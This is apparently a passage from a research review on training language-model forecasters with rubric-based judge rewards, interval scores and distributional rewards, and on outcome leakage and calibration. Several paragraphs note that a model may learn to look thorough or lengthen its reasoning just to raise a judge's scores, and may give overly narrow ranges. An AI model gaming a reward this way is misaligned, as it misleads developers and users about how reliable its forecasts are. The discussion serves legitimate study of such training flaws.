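Outcomes are a flawed reward because they arrive late for new questions and luck affects them. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) replace them with a rubric. A second language model, without access to the outcome, uses it to mark each stage of the research, covering the choice of searches, the treatment of evidence, the reasoning, the basis for the probability and the accuracy of the forecasting model's notes. This judge averages the marks into a reward between 0 and 1, but gives −1 for a serious fault such as an invented fact.

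Rating forecasts against a rubric still gives immediate feedback, so it could bring back the preference for whatever looks good at once. A rubric does improve on a thumbs-up button, because it penalizes probabilities that the evidence doesn't support. In terms of the earlier theory, a knowledgeable judge can impose much of the expected penalty for a miss before the miss occurs. But a judge that mistakes thoroughness for accuracy would train models to look thorough.

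Chai and colleagues prove that training on a rubric's marks can have the same effect as training on outcomes, with less noise, if the marks equal, on average, the reward the outcomes would have given. Their own data raise a doubt about whether that condition holds. Among 150 forecasts on 30 Polymarket questions, those with the reasoning errors they looked for turned out right about as often as those without. They conclude that outcomes cannot reveal bad reasoning, but the result could equally mean that these errors have little effect on accuracy.

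The trained models nevertheless forecast better. The best of them reduced the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a public test, and from 0.162 to 0.147 on 126 questions from Polymarket, where the market scored 0.134. The model was at least 90% confident in 26 of its Polymarket forecasts, and all 26 were right, so the rubric had not made it overconfident. But when the researchers used the same rubric and algorithm without dividing the research into stages, accuracy on the Polymarket questions fell from 69.8% to 65.1%.

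Training also lengthened the models' reasoning, by 16% in one version and 26% in another. The longer reasoning may have improved the forecasts, or it may only have raised the judge's scores. The main experiments include no model trained on outcomes, so they cannot show whether rewarding outcomes works better than rewarding the judge's scores. Developers could at least test a rubric before using it, by scoring resolved forecasts with it and checking whether those it rated highly also had better Brier scores.

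### From yes-or-no events to ranges

For a range, the interval score could replace the Brier score, with a minus sign because lower scores are better. No separate correctness term is needed, because the interval score already penalizes a range wide enough to be safe.

Large quantities would dominate such a reward unless developers used a logarithmic scale, as Qin and Andriushchenko do in their forecasting test. The score remains proper, because taking logarithms doesn't change which outcomes fall inside a range.

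Dividing rewards by their standard deviation would be as harmful here as it is for probabilities. Suppose a model's belief is normally distributed and it samples two intervals with the same midpoint, an honest 90% interval and a narrower one that contains the truth 65% of the time. The narrower interval gets the better interval score in about 69% of cases, because it scores better even when it misses slightly. Its average score is still 37% worse, because large misses are penalized so heavily. An algorithm that ignores the size of those misses would train the model to give the narrower interval.

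Researchers already use the interval score to evaluate language models. *FinBench* (2026), for instance, applies it to 80% ranges for financial returns. But no published experiment seems to have trained a language model on the interval score of the ranges it states.

The closest experiments use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which scores a whole distribution. Apart from a constant factor, it is a weighted average of the interval scores at every nominal level. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) adds the CRPS to a correctness reward for a model that predicts how fast a program will run. The model spreads probability over several bands of speed, and the CRPS penalizes probability far from the measured band more than probability just beside it.

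Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, have the model answer the same numerical question K times and treat the answers p₁ to p_K as its distribution. If the true value is y, the group's reward is

$$R = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}|p_k-y| + \frac{1}{2K^2}\sum_{k}\sum_{j}|p_k-p_j|$$

The first term rewards answers close to the truth, and the second rewards spread. Each answer earns the amount by which the group's reward would fall without it. If the true value is 5 and the model answers 3, 4 and 8, the 4 and the 8 each earn 0.36 and the 3 earns 0.11. The 8 is the furthest from the truth, but it earns as much as the 4 because it is the only sign that the value might be higher than 4.

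The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the speed and memory use of computer programs and three properties of molecules. They made 90% intervals from the spread of its answers, rescaling the spread the same way for every method. Coverage differed from 90% by an average of 3 percentage points with this reward and 15 points with ordinary fine-tuning on the correct values.

When the model was rewarded for how close each answer was to the truth, the gap from 90% coverage was 42 points. Coverage can exceed 90% by at most 10 points, so most of that gap must come from intervals that were too narrow. Rewarding closeness alone trains the model to repeat its best guess, even when every answer is scored against the true value. Removing the feedback delay is therefore not enough to produce honest ranges if the scoring rule rewards only how close each guess is.

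These intervals come from repeated answers, but a user who asks once sees only one answer. It should be possible to train a model to state the bounds itself using the news questions Qin and Andriushchenko used for testing, since each has a numerical answer. To test the timing argument directly, researchers could train one copy of the model on the interval score and another on immediate ratings of the same ranges, then compare their coverage on later events.

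### Leaks, missing outcomes and ordinary conversation

Training on past events works only if the model has no information about how they turned out. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways such information can leak in. Feature leakage occurs when the evidence includes information from after the cutoff, such as an article updated later. Parametric leakage occurs when the model's original training text already contained the outcome.

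Leaked answers can distort training as well as inflate test results. If an article reveals the answer, training rewards the model for near-certainty, and the model may carry that certainty into real forecasts. Ye and colleagues guard against parametric leakage by training only on forecasts dated after GLM-4.5-Air's release. The cutoffs in *Future-as-Label* precede Qwen3's release in April 2025, so its protection against this leakage depends on knowing exactly where Qwen3's training text ends.

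Both Lightning Rod studies discard questions that never get a clear answer, and the forecasts in the five-rule comparison cover at most 90 days. The models therefore train on events that resolve soon and attract enough news coverage to determine the outcome. The same selection would affect software estimates. A cancelled project has no final number of hours, and projects running far over budget are probably the most likely to be cancelled. A model trained only on finished projects would learn upper bounds that are too low.

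Errors in the recorded outcomes also affect what a model learns. If the system that checks the news were wrong at random 5% of the time, events with a 99% chance would appear to happen only 94% of the time, and training would teach the model to predict 94% for them.

It is also unclear how far calibration carries over to ordinary conversation. RLCR's calibration error was 3 points on the kind of question it had trained on but 21 points on the other tests, and even those required a short answer and a numerical confidence. The forecasting models always receive a yes-or-no question, or a list of outcomes, with an instruction to give probabilities. Someone who asks a chatbot how long a kitchen renovation will take gives no such instruction. Developers may also follow outcome training with preference training, and the second could undo some of the effect of the first. None of these experiments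 measured calibration after both stages, or recorded the ranges an outcome-trained model gives when nobody asks how sure it is.
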